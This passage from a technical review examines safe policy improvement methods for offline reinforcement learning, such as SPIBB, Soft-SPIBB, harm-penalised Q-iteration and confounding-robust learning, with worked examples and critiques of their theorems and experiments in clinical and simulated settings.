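The theorem doesn't help at realistic thresholds, so the evidence for SPIBB comes from experiments. The maze is a grid of 25 cells. A move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time and in another direction otherwise, and reaching the far corner earns a reward of 1. Laroche and colleagues repeated the process 100,000 times, with a fresh set of records each time. They report the average result over all runs and over the worst 1%.

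The worst 1% of the loose version's runs still beat the baseline on average. The strict version did slightly less well, and fell below the baseline only with a low threshold and records of just ten journeys. Ordinary learning beat the baseline on average, but its worst runs fell far below it, sometimes even with very large data sets.

Two other methods failed. The first chose the policy with the best worst-case result, without comparing it to the baseline. The records contained more examples of the cells in the middle of the maze than of any others, so estimates were most certain there, and the chosen policy stayed in those cells instead of heading for the goal. The second method added a safety test to the first, and it returned the baseline for every data set of fewer than 50,000 journeys.

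The other method, reward-adjusted learning, subtracts κ/√N from the estimated reward of an action with N records. In theory, κ should be about 100 in a problem where the highest reward is 1, but the method worked well at κ = 0.003. At 0.004 the penalty kept it from approaching the goal, and at 0.002 it behaved much like ordinary learning. At the best setting, its average matched that of loose SPIBB, but it still had some disastrous runs with small data sets.

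HCPI was close to safe in these tests. However, Laroche and colleagues used the setting that gave the best compromise in their experiments, which corresponds to only 10% confidence, so the tests give little evidence of how HCPI would perform at the setting a hospital would use.

Another experiment used records of randomly chosen moves, which breaks an assumption of the theorem. Both versions of SPIBB still did better than the other methods, but they weren't completely safe with thresholds of 10 or below and no more than 20 recorded journeys. The strict version now did slightly better than the loose one. A reasonable baseline mostly avoids bad actions, so an action that is rare in its records is probably worse than average, and dropping it usually helps. When moves are chosen at random, an action's rarity is not evidence that it is bad.

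#### When the baseline is already good

Laroche and colleagues also generated random models with 50 states and 4 actions, and baselines of varying quality, to see how much the results depended on the maze. With a baseline only slightly better than random choice, ordinary learning was safe and did best on average, while SPIBB was too cautious when data were scarce. With a baseline 90% of the way from random choice to the best policy, only the two versions of SPIBB avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs.

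They accept some loss even there. On a scale where the baseline scores 0 and the best policy scores 1, they still consider −0.5 a good result. With such a strong baseline, that score means falling from 90% to 85% of the way from random choice to the best policy. They say their theorem predicts a loss like this, but at the thresholds they used, it would have allowed practically any result.

A hospital with a poor protocol therefore needs SPIBB less than one with a good protocol does, but a hospital may not know whether its protocol is good.

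### Soft-SPIBB: a budget for uncertain changes

SPIBB treats an action with 24 records completely differently from one with 25. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the threshold with a budget. In every state, the new policy must satisfy

the sum over actions of e(x, a) × |π(a | x) − π0(a | x)| ≤ ε.

Changing an action's probability uses the budget in proportion to how uncertain the action is. Suppose, for simplicity, that the error of an action with N records is 1/√N. In the four-action example, the errors are 0.32, 0.16, 0.18 and 0.22. With a budget of 0.13, the best policy takes the actions with probabilities 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and its estimated average is 3.3, compared with 3.0 for SPIBB.

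The extra gain comes from choosing action 4 more often than the baseline does, which SPIBB would not allow. If action 4 is actually worth 0, this policy averages 1.3, below the baseline's 1.8. A smaller budget would limit both the loss and the gain.

In experiments on random models with a strong baseline, Soft-SPIBB did better than SPIBB on average and in the worst 1% of runs. When the same budget was used for baselines of all qualities, even the worst 0.1% of runs were safe, except with the strongest baseline and fewer than 20 recorded journeys. An approximate version took only about twice as long as ordinary learning.

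#### The gap in the proof

Nadjahi and colleagues prove two theorems. The first limits the loss to ε Vmax/(1 − γ) if, in every state, the new policy is estimated to do at least as well as the baseline when the baseline takes over afterwards. The algorithm meets this condition if it improves the policy once and then stops. Stopping then was no safer in practice, and when there was plenty of data, the policy fell short of the best one. The limit is also very loose: with γ = 0.95 and ε = 2, the budget in their main comparison on random models, it allows a loss of 40 Vmax.

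The second theorem allows repeated improvement, but it also assumes that, after any action, the average error of the baseline's next action is at most κ times the error of the current one, with κ below 1/γ. For γ = 0.95, this limit is about 1.05.

This assumption fails easily. Suppose an action with 400 records always leads to a state that patients reach in no other way, and the baseline chooses among four actions there with equal probability, so each has about 100 records. Errors shrink with the square root of the count, so they are twice as large for these actions as for the first, and κ would have to be at least 2. One such state is enough to break the assumption. The second theorem therefore doesn't cover many ordinary problems, and the usual form of Soft-SPIBB has good experimental results but no proof that applies. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) examines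 which of these variants are provably safe.

### When nobody has written the baseline down

A hospital's baseline is often simply what its doctors do, and no one can state the probability that a doctor will prescribe a drug. SPIBB needs those probabilities. The obvious solution is to estimate them: if the doctors gave the drug to 30 of the 40 recorded patients in some state, use 0.75. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, show that this adds to the margin ζ an amount

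[2 Rmax / (1 − γ)] √[(3 |X| |A| + 4 ln(1/δ')) / (2n)],

where Rmax is the largest size of a single reward and n is the number of complete journeys or patient histories. The failure probability also rises, by 2δ'. The formula counts whole histories because the steps within a history depend on each other, so a thousand observations of one patient are worth much less than one observation each of a thousand patients.

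For 25 states and 4 actions, with γ = 0.95, Rmax = 1 and δ' = 0.05, the extra margin is about 5 with 10,000 histories. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 25 million histories. The proof is also partly informal, because Simão and colleagues argue but don't prove that an estimate made from the records must be closer to those records than one made from separate data.

Raising the threshold m cannot reduce the extra margin. Simão and colleagues explain that if it could, someone with no data could pretend that the best possible policy had produced the empty record, and copy that policy.

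In random models, using an estimated baseline did surprisingly little damage, and average results were slightly better than with the true baseline. The estimated baseline takes the best action too often in some states and too rarely in others. Simão and colleagues suggest that the learned policy benefits from the first kind of error and can avoid the states with the second kind.

#### Decision points

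Another solution is to leave decisions to the doctors unless the records support a recommendation. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) recommends an action only if the records contain enough examples of it and its estimated value is at least the baseline's average in that state. A state with such an action is called a decision point. In all other states, the method defers to whoever made the decisions before.

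In the four-action example, the baseline averages 2.6. Only actions 2 and 3 have enough records, and only action 3 beats that average, so the method recommends action 3 every time. The baseline's average comes from all 100 visits to the state, so the method doesn't need a separate estimate for each rare action. It then plans only over decision points and treats everything the doctors do between two of them as a single step.

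The method can learn a policy without the baseline's probabilities, but evaluating that policy before use requires access to the baseline, for instance through a trial in which doctors don't see the recommendations. Sharma and colleagues also prove a guarantee that does not weaken as the number of states and actions grows, which removes the 2^|X| that made SPIBB's theorem require so much data. The method also produces a short list of changes that a clinician can read and dispute.

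An imagined example illustrates a criticism of methods that penalise every rarely visited state. Suppose 1,000 patients received a treatment and then moved to 200 different states, with about five patients in each, and most of them did well. A method that penalises each state for having only five records will reject the treatment, although 1,000 patients are enough to show that it works. The decision-point method would recommend the treatment because it compares outcomes at the moment of choice.

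### Neural networks

All of these methods count how often each state occurs. When a state is a set of measurements, such as position and speed, the same state rarely occurs twice. Laroche and colleagues therefore count similar states. A recorded example of the same action counts as 1 minus its distance from the current state, or 0 if that distance is more than 1. Examples at distances of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5 give a count of 0.8 + 0.3 + 0 = 1.1. This method works only if distance is a good guide to similarity, and none of the theorems covers it.

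They added these counts to DQN, a standard method that trains a neural network to predict the value of each action, and tested the result on a simulated helicopter. The helicopter has to fly from one corner of a square to the opposite one. It scores from −1 to 10 when it leaves the square, with higher scores for leaving closer to the target, and −1 if it flies too fast. From the same set of records, ordinary DQN learned very different policies depending on the random numbers used in training, so a user can end up with a poor policy through bad luck in the training as well as in the data.

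The most detailed results come from Simão and colleagues, who trained each method on 1,000 sets of records. "Low run" in the table is the score that 1% of runs fell below. The estimated baselines come from a second neural network trained to imitate the records.

| Method | Average, 10,000 steps | Low run, 10,000 steps | Average, 3,000 steps | Low run, 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.27 | 2.18 | 2.27 | 2.18 |
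| Ordinary learning (Double-DQN) | 0.25 | −1.00 | −0.77 | −1.00 |
| Reward-adjusted learning | 3.16 | 0.23 | 0.37 | −0.99 |
| SPIBB, known baseline | 3.34 | 2.39 | 2.85 | 1.90 |
| Soft-SPIBB, known baseline | 3.54 | 2.82 | 2.99 | 2.31 |
| SPIBB, estimated baseline | 2.97 | 2.15 | 2.29 | 1.43 |
| Soft-SPIBB, estimated baseline | 3.30 | 2.47 | 2.48 | 1.71 |

With 10,000 steps, reward-adjusted learning averages 3.16 and SPIBB with an estimated baseline averages 2.97. But the low run is 0.23 for reward-adjusted learning and 2.15 for SPIBB, so someone who will train a policy once and use it for years has good reason to prefer SPIBB.

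The table also helps clarify a disagreement about estimating the baseline. Simão and colleagues conclude that it reduces performance only slightly, while Sharma and colleagues say that SPIBB gets much worse without the true baseline. With 10,000 steps, SPIBB with an estimated baseline still beat the true baseline in 97% of runs. With 3,000 steps, it did so in only 58%, and its average was hardly better than the true baseline's. The estimated baseline is a poor policy, with an average of 1.88 after 10,000 steps and 1.47 after 3,000, so falling back on it is not the same as falling back on the true baseline. Leaving the decision to the doctors avoids this problem.

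In nearly all the experiments in this section, the researchers chose thresholds and budgets after seeing how policies performed in the simulator. For the helicopter, SPIBB's threshold was 3 with 10,000 steps and 1 with 3,000. A hospital can't try out several thresholds on its patients, and the threshold prescribed by the theorems would be in the millions. It is reassuring that the results did not depend very closely on the exact setting, but a hospital's problem may be very different from the helicopter problem.

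#### Pessimism relative to the baseline

Large models can also use the idea behind robust baseline regret, without counting anything. Adversarially Trained Actor Critic is one method of this kind. Instead of a set of plausible transition models, we take a set of plausible value functions. Each of these assigns a value f(x, a) to taking action a in state x, and fits the records about as well as the others do. Writing f(x, π) for the average of f over the actions that π would take, we choose the policy that maximises

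the minimum, over plausible f, of the average of f(x, π) − f(x, π0) over the recorded states.

The baseline again scores exactly zero, whatever f is, so the chosen policy can't score below zero. If f is the new policy's true value function and the baseline produced the records, the average difference (with later steps discounted) is proportional to the true gain over the baseline. So as long as the true value function is in the set, a score of zero or more means that the new policy is no worse than the baseline, apart from sampling error. A cautious user can make the set larger, which makes improvements harder to find but doesn't make the chosen policy worse than the baseline. The argument fails if the neural network can't represent the true value function or if training doesn't find the minimum.

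## How does offline learning trade reward against harm over many decisions?

The methods in the previous section judge a policy by its average return, so they can choose one that leaves many patients worse off. Li and colleagues designed an offline learning method that penalizes harm, so it accepts a lower average return whenever that avoids enough harm.

### Subtracting harm from the records

In the first stage, the analyst adjusts the recorded outcomes:

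1. For each action, fit a model of the mean outcome in each state and another of how widely outcomes vary around that mean.
2. Choose a reference action a' and a correlation ρ, and use the Gaussian copula formula to estimate the harm rate of every action in every state.
3. Replace each recorded outcome Y with R = Y − β HR(x; a, a'), where a is the recorded action.

The penalty β is the amount of outcome we would give up to avoid one harmful decision. If β = 5 and an operation has a harm rate of 0.5, an outcome of 4 after the operation becomes 4 − 5 × 0.5 = 1.5.

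The published algorithm makes no exception for records in which doctors took the reference action, so the analyst has to set the harm rate in those records to zero. Otherwise, for any ρ below 1, the method subtracts β/2 for harm that cannot exist.

The second stage is a standard algorithm called fitted Q-iteration. It estimates Q(x, a), the total adjusted outcome we can expect from taking action a in state x and the best actions afterwards. It starts with Q = 0 everywhere and repeats two steps:

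- For each record, calculate R + γ × (the highest current Q among the actions available in the next state).
- Fit a new Q to these numbers by least squares.

Each round looks one step further ahead. After the last round, the policy takes the action with the highest Q in each state.

Here is an invented case with two decisions, where the reference action is to leave the patient alone:

| Choice | Outcome | Harm rate | Adjusted outcome (β = 5) |
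|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1: drug, which leads to a resistant infection | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Day 1: no drug, which leads to a mild infection | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Day 2, resistant infection: surgery | 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Day 2, resistant infection: no surgery | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Day 2, mild infection: no surgery | 3 | 0 | 3 |

After one round, Q equals the adjusted outcomes. In the second round, with γ = 0.9, the drug scores 2 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 3.35 and no drug scores 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so the policy withholds the drug. Without the penalty, the drug would score higher, 5.6 to 3.7. The drug harms nobody on day 1, but it leads to a state where the best treatment is harmful, and the penalty for that later harm lowers the drug's score on day 1.

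Because the first stage changes only the records, the analyst can also use them with other offline learning algorithms.

### From a penalty to a cap

J_Y(π) is a policy's discounted total outcome, and J_HR(π) is its discounted total harm. The learner tries to maximise J_Y − β J_HR, where β is the penalty on harm. If π* maximises this score and has total harm h, then no policy with harm of h or less can have a better outcome, because it would also have a better score. So for every penalty, the policy that maximises the score also has the best outcome under some cap on harm.

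The reverse isn't always true. Suppose there are three policies:

| Policy | Total outcome | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 4 | 0.3 |
| Aggressive | 10 | 0.5 |

With harm capped at 0.3, the middle policy is the best of the three, but no value of β gives it the highest score. The aggressive policy scores highest when β is below 20, and the cautious one when β is above 20. A hospital could do better than the middle policy by using the aggressive policy for a random 60% of patients and the cautious one for the rest, which gives an outcome of 6 with harm of 0.3. Fitted Q-iteration doesn't search for such mixtures. To meet a cap, a hospital would have to try several values of β and estimate the harm of each resulting policy.

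### What the theorems guarantee

Li and colleagues prove two theorems. They assume bounded outcomes, a Markov decision process and no hidden confounding, and they also need the following:

- **Known copula.** The Gaussian copula, or whichever one the analyst chose, is correct, and so is its ρ.
- **Linear values.** Q is a weighted sum of d known features of the state and action.
- **Completeness.** If we start from any function of this form, one round of the algorithm with unlimited data gives another function of the same form.
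- **Coverage.** The records vary enough to estimate the weight of every feature. A number λ0 above zero measures how much they vary.

Completeness is a strong assumption because each round takes the maximum over actions, and the maximum of several linear functions is usually not linear. Completeness does hold if there are few enough states and actions to give each state-action pair its own feature.

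The first theorem concerns regret, which is how far the learned policy's penalised score falls below that of π*. With probability at least 1 − n^(−κ) − d exp(−nλ0/8), the regret is at most

4ε√d / [λ0(1 − γ)²] + 2CdMκ log(n) / [λ0(1 − γ)³√n] + 2γ^K(M + β) / (1 − γ)².

The first term comes from errors in the estimated harm rates. The second comes from fitting Q to only n records, where M is the largest possible size of an outcome, C is a constant and κ sets the confidence level. The third comes from stopping after K rounds.

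In the proof, ε is an upper limit on the error in the adjusted outcomes, which is β times the error in the harm rates. Suppose there are ten equally common combinations of state and action, so that d = 10 and λ0 = 0.1, with γ = 0.9, β = 5 and outcomes between −1 and 1. If the harm rates are accurate to within one percentage point, ε is 0.05 and the first term of the bound alone is about 630. The bound is uninformative in this case because any two policies' penalised scores differ by at most 70.

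With ten measured features and a fairly smooth harm rate, halving the error takes about 128 times as many patients. If ρ is wrong, some error will remain no matter how many patients are added.

Low regret doesn't by itself mean low harm, since a policy could cause more harm than π* and make up for it with better outcomes. The second theorem therefore adds a margin condition, which limits how often the best two actions are nearly tied. Let Δ(x) be the gap between their Q values in state x. For every t above zero,

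Pr(0 < Δ(x) < t) ≤ C_Δ t^α.

A large α means that near-ties are rare. If R is the regret bound from the first theorem, then with the same probability

|J_HR(learned policy) − J_HR(π*)| ≤ [2/(1 − γ)] (C_Δ + 1) [(1 − γ)R]^(α/(α+1)).

A wrong choice loses a lot of reward where the gap is large, so a policy with low regret rarely makes one there. The margin condition ensures that few states have small gaps. The learned policy must therefore take the same action as π* in most states. With α = 1, making the harm bound ten times smaller requires a regret bound 100 times smaller.

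The last step of the proof seems to leave out a factor. One wrong action can lead to a state in which even the right actions cause harm for many steps. Allowing for this multiplies the bound by 1/[2(1 − γ)], which is 5 when γ = 0.9.

Both theorems compare the learned policy with π*. They don't bound the harm π* causes or compare either policy with the baseline.

### The simulations

Li and colleagues tested the method on two simulated problems with 1,000 people, each of whom had 20 decisions between treatment and no treatment. They used a small neural network for Q, so the theorems, which assume a linear Q, don't cover these experiments. The table gives results for the simpler problem. "Average harm" is based on the size of losses relative to no treatment.

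| Policy | Total outcome | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.30 | 0.126 |
| β = 0.1 | 2.26 | 0.070 |
| β = 0.3 | 2.06 | 0.047 |
| β = 0.5 | 1.71 | 0.043 |
| β = 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.043 |
| Random choice | 1.55 | 0.134 |
| Policy that produced the data | 1.25 | 0.133 |

A small penalty (β = 0.1) cuts harm by almost half and lowers the outcome by less than 2%. The paper's main charts show this result but give the penalty as 0.5, although the numbers behind them match 0.1. At 0.5, the outcome is 26% lower than with no penalty.

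Raising β from 0.5 to 0.9 greatly lowers the outcome without reducing the measured harm. The printed formula for average harm may explain part of this. It adds up the harm treatment would do in every state people reach, whether or not the policy treats them there, so a policy that never treats anyone could still have an average harm above zero.

At β = 0.9, the learned policy also has a worse average outcome than the policy that produced the data. If a hospital replaced its baseline with the learned policy, the new policy would fail the ordinary test of safe policy improvement by a wide margin.

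In both problems, a person's two potential outcomes share the same random noise, so treatment harms either everyone in a given state or no one there. A policy that maximised the average immediate outcome would harm no one. The learner without a penalty causes harm because it chooses actions with worse immediate outcomes to reach better states later. The simulations therefore don't test the case that motivates the method, where a treatment helps most people in a state and harms the rest.

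### The HIV study

The second test used data from *The Health Gym* (2022), in which Kuo, Polizzotto and colleagues created records for 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months. They trained one neural network to generate records and another to distinguish these from the records of real patients in a European database. They then checked that the synthetic data had similar distributions and correlations to the real data.

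Li and colleagues sorted the drug combinations into four treatments and used one of them as the reference action. With ρ = 0, they obtained these estimates:

| Policy | Outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 6.06 | 0.268 |
| β = 3 | 5.32 | 0.122 |
| β = 5 | 5.11 | 0.081 |
| β = 7 | 5.10 | 0.065 |
| Random choice | 3.36 | 0.339 |
| Past practice | 3.35 | 0.383 |

A penalty of β = 5 cuts the harm rate by 70% and the outcome by 16%, but both are still far better than in past practice. With ρ at 0.5 or 1, the same penalty cuts harm by just under 60%.

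One reason to doubt these figures is that the harm rates come from the same estimated model that set the penalties, so a policy trained to avoid actions with high estimated harm will do well even if the estimates are wrong. Another is that the harm rates for the policies without a penalty are identical at all three values of ρ, although the formula depends on ρ. Li and colleagues may have calculated them only once, in which case the comparison is fair for at most one value of ρ.

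To estimate outcomes, they took the months in which a patient's recorded treatment matched the new policy's choice and weighted each by the inverse of that treatment's overall share of the records. A patient's thirtieth month counts if the treatment matched in that month, whatever she took in the previous 29. The estimate therefore describes the new policy's choices in states that past treatment produced. It can't show whether following the policy for five years would lead patients to better states, and that long-term effect is the main reason to use a method for series of decisions.

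The weights also ignore the fact that doctors treat different patients differently. Suppose half of all patient-months are healthy ones with an outcome of 8, half are unhealthy ones with an outcome of 1, and treatment makes no difference. Doctors give drug A in 90% of healthy months and 10% of unhealthy ones, and drug B otherwise. Each drug accounts for half of the records, so every record gets the same weight:

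| Policy | Estimated outcome | True outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Always drug A | 7.3 | 4.5 |
| Random choice | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Past practice | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The HIV results have the same pattern. Random choice and past practice score almost the same, and the learned policy scores far higher. The evaluation can't rule out that this advantage is not real, though the pattern doesn't prove that either. Weights based on each patient's state would have corrected the error in the example.

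In five of the nine combinations of β and ρ, the policy trained with the penalty has a lower penalised score than the policy trained without it, even though the first was meant to maximise that score. With β = 3 and ρ = 0, for example, the policy trained with the penalty scores 5.32 − 3 × 0.122 = 4.95, and the policy trained without it scores 6.06 − 3 × 0.268 = 5.26. Either the learning fell well short of the best policy, or these monthly averages are a poor measure of the discounted totals that the training was meant to maximise.

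The treatments are hard to interpret. If the numerical codes follow the order in which Kuo and colleagues list the drugs, one group combines patients on rilpivirine with patients who took no drug of that class. A doctor couldn't use a harm rate for that group to decide what to prescribe.

The outcome may not suit the harm formula either, because the formula assumes a single bell curve. *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models*, which uses records from the same European database, scores HIV treatment by immune cell count and viral load, and adds five points when the virus is undetectable. Li and colleagues take their outcome function from a different paper, but if it has a similar jump, outcomes will form two clusters.

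### Combining a harm penalty with a baseline guarantee

A hospital could compare a policy with its baseline by applying a test such as HCPI to the adjusted outcomes. Li and colleagues don't derive what this would guarantee, but doing so takes only a few lines.

Suppose the baseline always takes the same action in a given state, and we measure harm against that action. The baseline's total harm is then zero, so its penalised score is simply J_Y(π0). Safe policy improvement on the adjusted outcomes means that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

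J_Y(π) − β J_HR(π) ≥ J_Y(π0) − ζ.

Rearranging gives

J_Y(π) − J_Y(π0) ≥ β J_HR(π) − ζ.

The average gain is at least β times the total harm, minus the margin ζ. Since harm can't be negative, the average can't fall by more than ζ. The total harm is at most (gain + ζ)/β. One test gives both limits, but it counts harm step by step and can miss losses that appear later.

The harm rates are estimates. If each is within η of the true rate, we have to subtract a further βη/(1 − γ) from the right-hand side. For example, γ = 0 for a single decision. If β = 2, ζ = 0.01 and η = 0.02, a policy that passes and raises survival by 6 percentage points harms at most (0.06 + 0.01 + 0.04)/2 = 5.5% of patients.

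The hospital could use the upper limit on harm from the data instead of relying on a copula. Sampling error would then be the only error left, but fewer policies would pass. Giving everyone the sepsis drug from the earlier example gains 6 points with a worst-case harm of 25%, so with no margin it would pass only if β were at most 0.24.

If the records come from a baseline that always takes the same action in a given state, there is no overlap, so the hospital needs records from a policy that varied its choices. If the baseline randomises, the penalty must depend on which action each patient would have received, as in the policy transitions of Scauda and colleagues.

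#### Separate guarantees for outcome and harm

The argument fails if we measure harm against a fixed action, such as no treatment, because the baseline then causes harm too. Suppose the baseline has a total outcome of 5 and total harm of 0.5, while a new policy has an outcome of 4 and harm of 0.1. With β = 5, their penalised scores are 2.5 and 3.5, so the new policy passes even though its average outcome is lower.

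*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem for any set of objectives. The user weights the objectives and the method maximises their weighted sum, but the new policy must also be no worse than the baseline on each objective, up to a margin. The method uses Soft-SPIBB's budget for uncertain changes and also requires that, in every state, the new choice of actions has an estimated value at least as high as the baseline's on each objective. The guarantee for each objective is as loose as Soft-SPIBB's.

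The experiments used 100 random mazes with two objectives, reaching a goal quickly and avoiding pits. Ordinary learning on the weighted sum of these objectives often did worse than the baseline policy on one of them, however much data it had. With separate conditions for the two objectives, this happened in less than 10% of cases, the permitted limit.

They also used intensive-care records from 20,954 sepsis patients. The two objectives were survival and avoiding treatments that doctors had rarely used in similar cases. The table gives estimated scores when the user put all the weight on survival.

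| Policy | Survival score (higher is better) | Rare-treatment score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Ordinary learning | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| With separate conditions | 66.1 | 13.4 |

The separate conditions prevented a large rise in rare treatments, but estimated survival barely improved. The estimates for ordinary learning are the least reliable because they depend on treatments with few records. When the user gave both objectives equal weight, both methods scored about 87 on survival and about 2.5 on rare treatments.

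The equal-weight policy was also closer to what doctors do. In 722 of the 750 patient states, doctors usually gave no vasopressors. The policy trained on survival alone recommended these drugs in 562 of those 722 states, while the method with separate conditions recommended them in 93.

A hospital could use harm relative to no treatment as the second objective. This would keep both the average outcome and the harm close to the baseline's level or better. Policy-relative harm is zero for the baseline, so using it instead would rule out any change that harms anyone, except for harm within the allowed margin.

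### Allowing no harm at all

Vaskov and colleagues aim for zero harm in their vehicle simulations, using a definition adapted from Richens and colleagues. They raise the penalty for harm during training until the vehicle meets the zero-harm constraint. The vehicle can still improve because only breaches of the safety limits count as harm. If a rover takes a longer route than it needed to, for example, it loses some reward, but this does not count as harm.

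Comparing the learned policy with a default policy also solves a problem in training. If a crash is unavoidable from some starting positions, a method that penalises every crash will keep raising the penalty without ever meeting its constraint. In the rover task, the default policy was to brake and steer towards the centre of the track, which would break the limits from half of the starting positions.

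The second task was to park a lorry with a trailer of unknown length. The default policy was to brake hard without turning the wheel further. Vaskov and colleagues tested each trained policy from 20,000 starting positions. The success rates cover only positions from which the default policy would have stayed safe.

| Constraint during training | Rover: success | Rover: harm | Lorry: success | Lorry: harm |
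|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average breach no worse than the default's | 96% | 6% | 79% | 23% |
| The same, checked in every state reached | 97% | 5% | 90% | 14% |
| No harm, measured by size | 96% | 5% | 93% | 11% |
| No harm, measured by probability | 99% | 2% | 93% | 17% |

The two harm constraints gave the best result in each task, although neither reduced harm to zero. Comparing only averages worked fairly well for the rover but badly for the lorry. Two earlier methods, which started training only from positions chosen to be safe, caused harm in 6% and 9% of rover runs and in 18% and 20% of lorry runs.

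The extra simulations lengthened training by only 5% for the rover and 25% for the lorry. But the results depend on hand-designed default policies. The trained lorry sometimes stayed safe from positions where braking alone failed, so better driving was possible there. If it had crashed there, but no worse than the default policy did, the measure would have recorded no harm.

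## What happens to the guarantees when past decisions had hidden reasons or left no comparison?

A hospital that learns from ordinary records instead of a randomised trial usually has to assume that there was overlap and no hidden confounding. It also has to assume that future patients will respond as past ones did. If any of these assumptions is false, a policy can pass a safety test and still be worse than the baseline, and more records of the same kind won't reveal the mistake.

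### A safety test that passes a harmful policy

Suppose half of a ward's patients are frail, but the files don't record frailty. A drug raises every patient's chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and doctors give it mainly to frail patients.

| Patients | Share given the drug | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frail (half) | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Others (half) | 20% | 90% | 80% |
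| True average | | 70% | 60% |
| Average in the files | 50% | 58% | 72% |

Most of the treated patients were frail, so in the records the drug seems to lower survival by 14 points. An offline learning method would therefore choose a policy that never gives the drug. Importance weighting estimates that 72% of patients would survive under this policy, compared with 65% under current practice. With 10,000 test cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of about 70%, so the new policy passes an HCPI-style test. In reality, only 60% of patients would survive, which is five more deaths per hundred patients than under current practice.

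The failure probability δ covers only chance variation in which patients are in the records. Here the test would typically start to pass the harmful policy at about 1,200 cases, and more cases would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

The error can also go the other way. In *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) point out that if doctors prescribe a drug only to the patients who benefit most, it will look effective for everyone. They also cite an observational study by the Women's Health Initiative, in which women on hormone replacement therapy had 40–50% less coronary heart disease. In the parallel randomised trial, heart disease rose so much among treated women that the researchers stopped that arm early. One common explanation is that women who chose the therapy also tended to exercise and eat well, which the records didn't fully capture.

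### Limiting how much hidden factors can matter

Kallus and Zhou deal with this by assuming a limit, Γ, on how far hidden factors shift the odds of treatment. The analyst first estimates each patient's odds of getting the treatment she got, using the recorded features. Her true odds, which may also depend on how she would respond, must then satisfy

1/Γ ≤ true odds / estimated odds ≤ Γ.

Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. With Γ = 2, a patient whose estimated chance was 50% may have had a true chance anywhere from 33% to 67%. Her weight, one divided by that chance, can then be anywhere from 1.5 to 3 instead of exactly 2.

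The worst case for withdrawing the drug gives the lowest weight to untreated patients who survived and the highest to those who died. Dividing by the total weight gives the lowest survival rate that the limit allows:

| Γ | Lowest survival if nobody gets the drug | Decision (current practice: 65%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | Withdraw the drug |
| 1.2 | 68% | Withdraw the drug |
| 1.5 | 63% | Keep current practice |
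| 2 | 56% | Keep current practice |

The range includes the true rate of 60% once Γ reaches about 1.7. Frailty changes the odds of treatment by a factor of four, but it only partly predicts who survives, so a Γ below four is enough.

Kallus and Zhou choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much worse a policy does than the baseline. As in Petrik and colleagues' method, the baseline has zero regret against itself, so the method can always return the baseline when no change is safe, as long as the baseline is among the policies considered. If Γ is large enough and there is overlap, the chosen policy is no worse than the baseline apart from sampling error, even though the hospital doesn't know the drug's true effect. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of records.

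Their baseline is a rule that uses recorded features, such as "treat nobody". If the baseline is instead the doctors' judgement, falling back on it has to mean leaving the decisions to the doctors. Suppose the drug raised survival by 20 points among frail patients and lowered it by 20 points among the others. The doctors' choices would then save 6 more patients in 100 than giving nobody the drug. A policy that matched the doctors' overall treatment rate by giving the drug to a random half of patients would save no more than giving it to nobody.

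Hidden confounding also makes the choice of baseline more important. The worst case then depends on which patients the new policy and the baseline treat differently, so a different baseline can lead to a different policy. If there is no hidden confounding, changing the baseline adds the same amount to every policy's regret, and the best policy stays the same. Two 2025 papers, *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* and *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, also look for the best worst-case gain over a baseline. The second derives a formula for the bound on regret, and in its simulations the estimator based on this formula performed better than Kallus and Zhou's as confounding grew stronger.

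Allowing for the worst case in every record can be too cautious if only a few decisions had hidden reasons. Kallus and Zhou therefore offer a version that also limits the average change in the weights. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) instead allows unlimited confounding for a limited share of people. Suppose that share is 10% in the frailty example. At worst, all of those patients got the drug and would have died without it, so survival without the drug would be 0.9 × 72%, or about 65%, which is no better than current practice. Hidden reasons behind one decision in ten would therefore be enough to remove the case for withdrawal.

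#### The hormone therapy experiment

Kallus and Zhou tested their method on the hormone therapy data. They learned policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome was systolic blood pressure, minus an invented bonus for treated women to represent benefits such as relief from menopause symptoms. The baseline was to treat nobody. With a bonus of 0.93 points, the results were:

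| Γ used in learning | Average outcome compared with treating nobody (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | +0.24 |
| 1.11 | +0.25 |
| 1.15 | −0.21 |
| 1.20 | −0.47 |
| 1.25 | −0.13 |
| 1.35 | +0.08 |

The method's policy did better than the baseline with Γ between 1.15 and 1.25, but worse with Γ close to 1, where the method practically ignores hidden confounding.

These differences are small enough to be partly due to chance. Blood pressure typically varies by more than 15 points between people, so even in a trial of this size, the estimate for a policy that treats everyone has a standard error of roughly 0.3. The pattern also changes with the bonus. With a bonus of 1.21, the policy learned at Γ = 1.15 did 0.48 points worse than treating nobody, even though a larger bonus makes treatment more attractive. The experiment shows that ignoring confounding can lead to a worse policy, but it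 is weak evidence that any particular Γ is safe.

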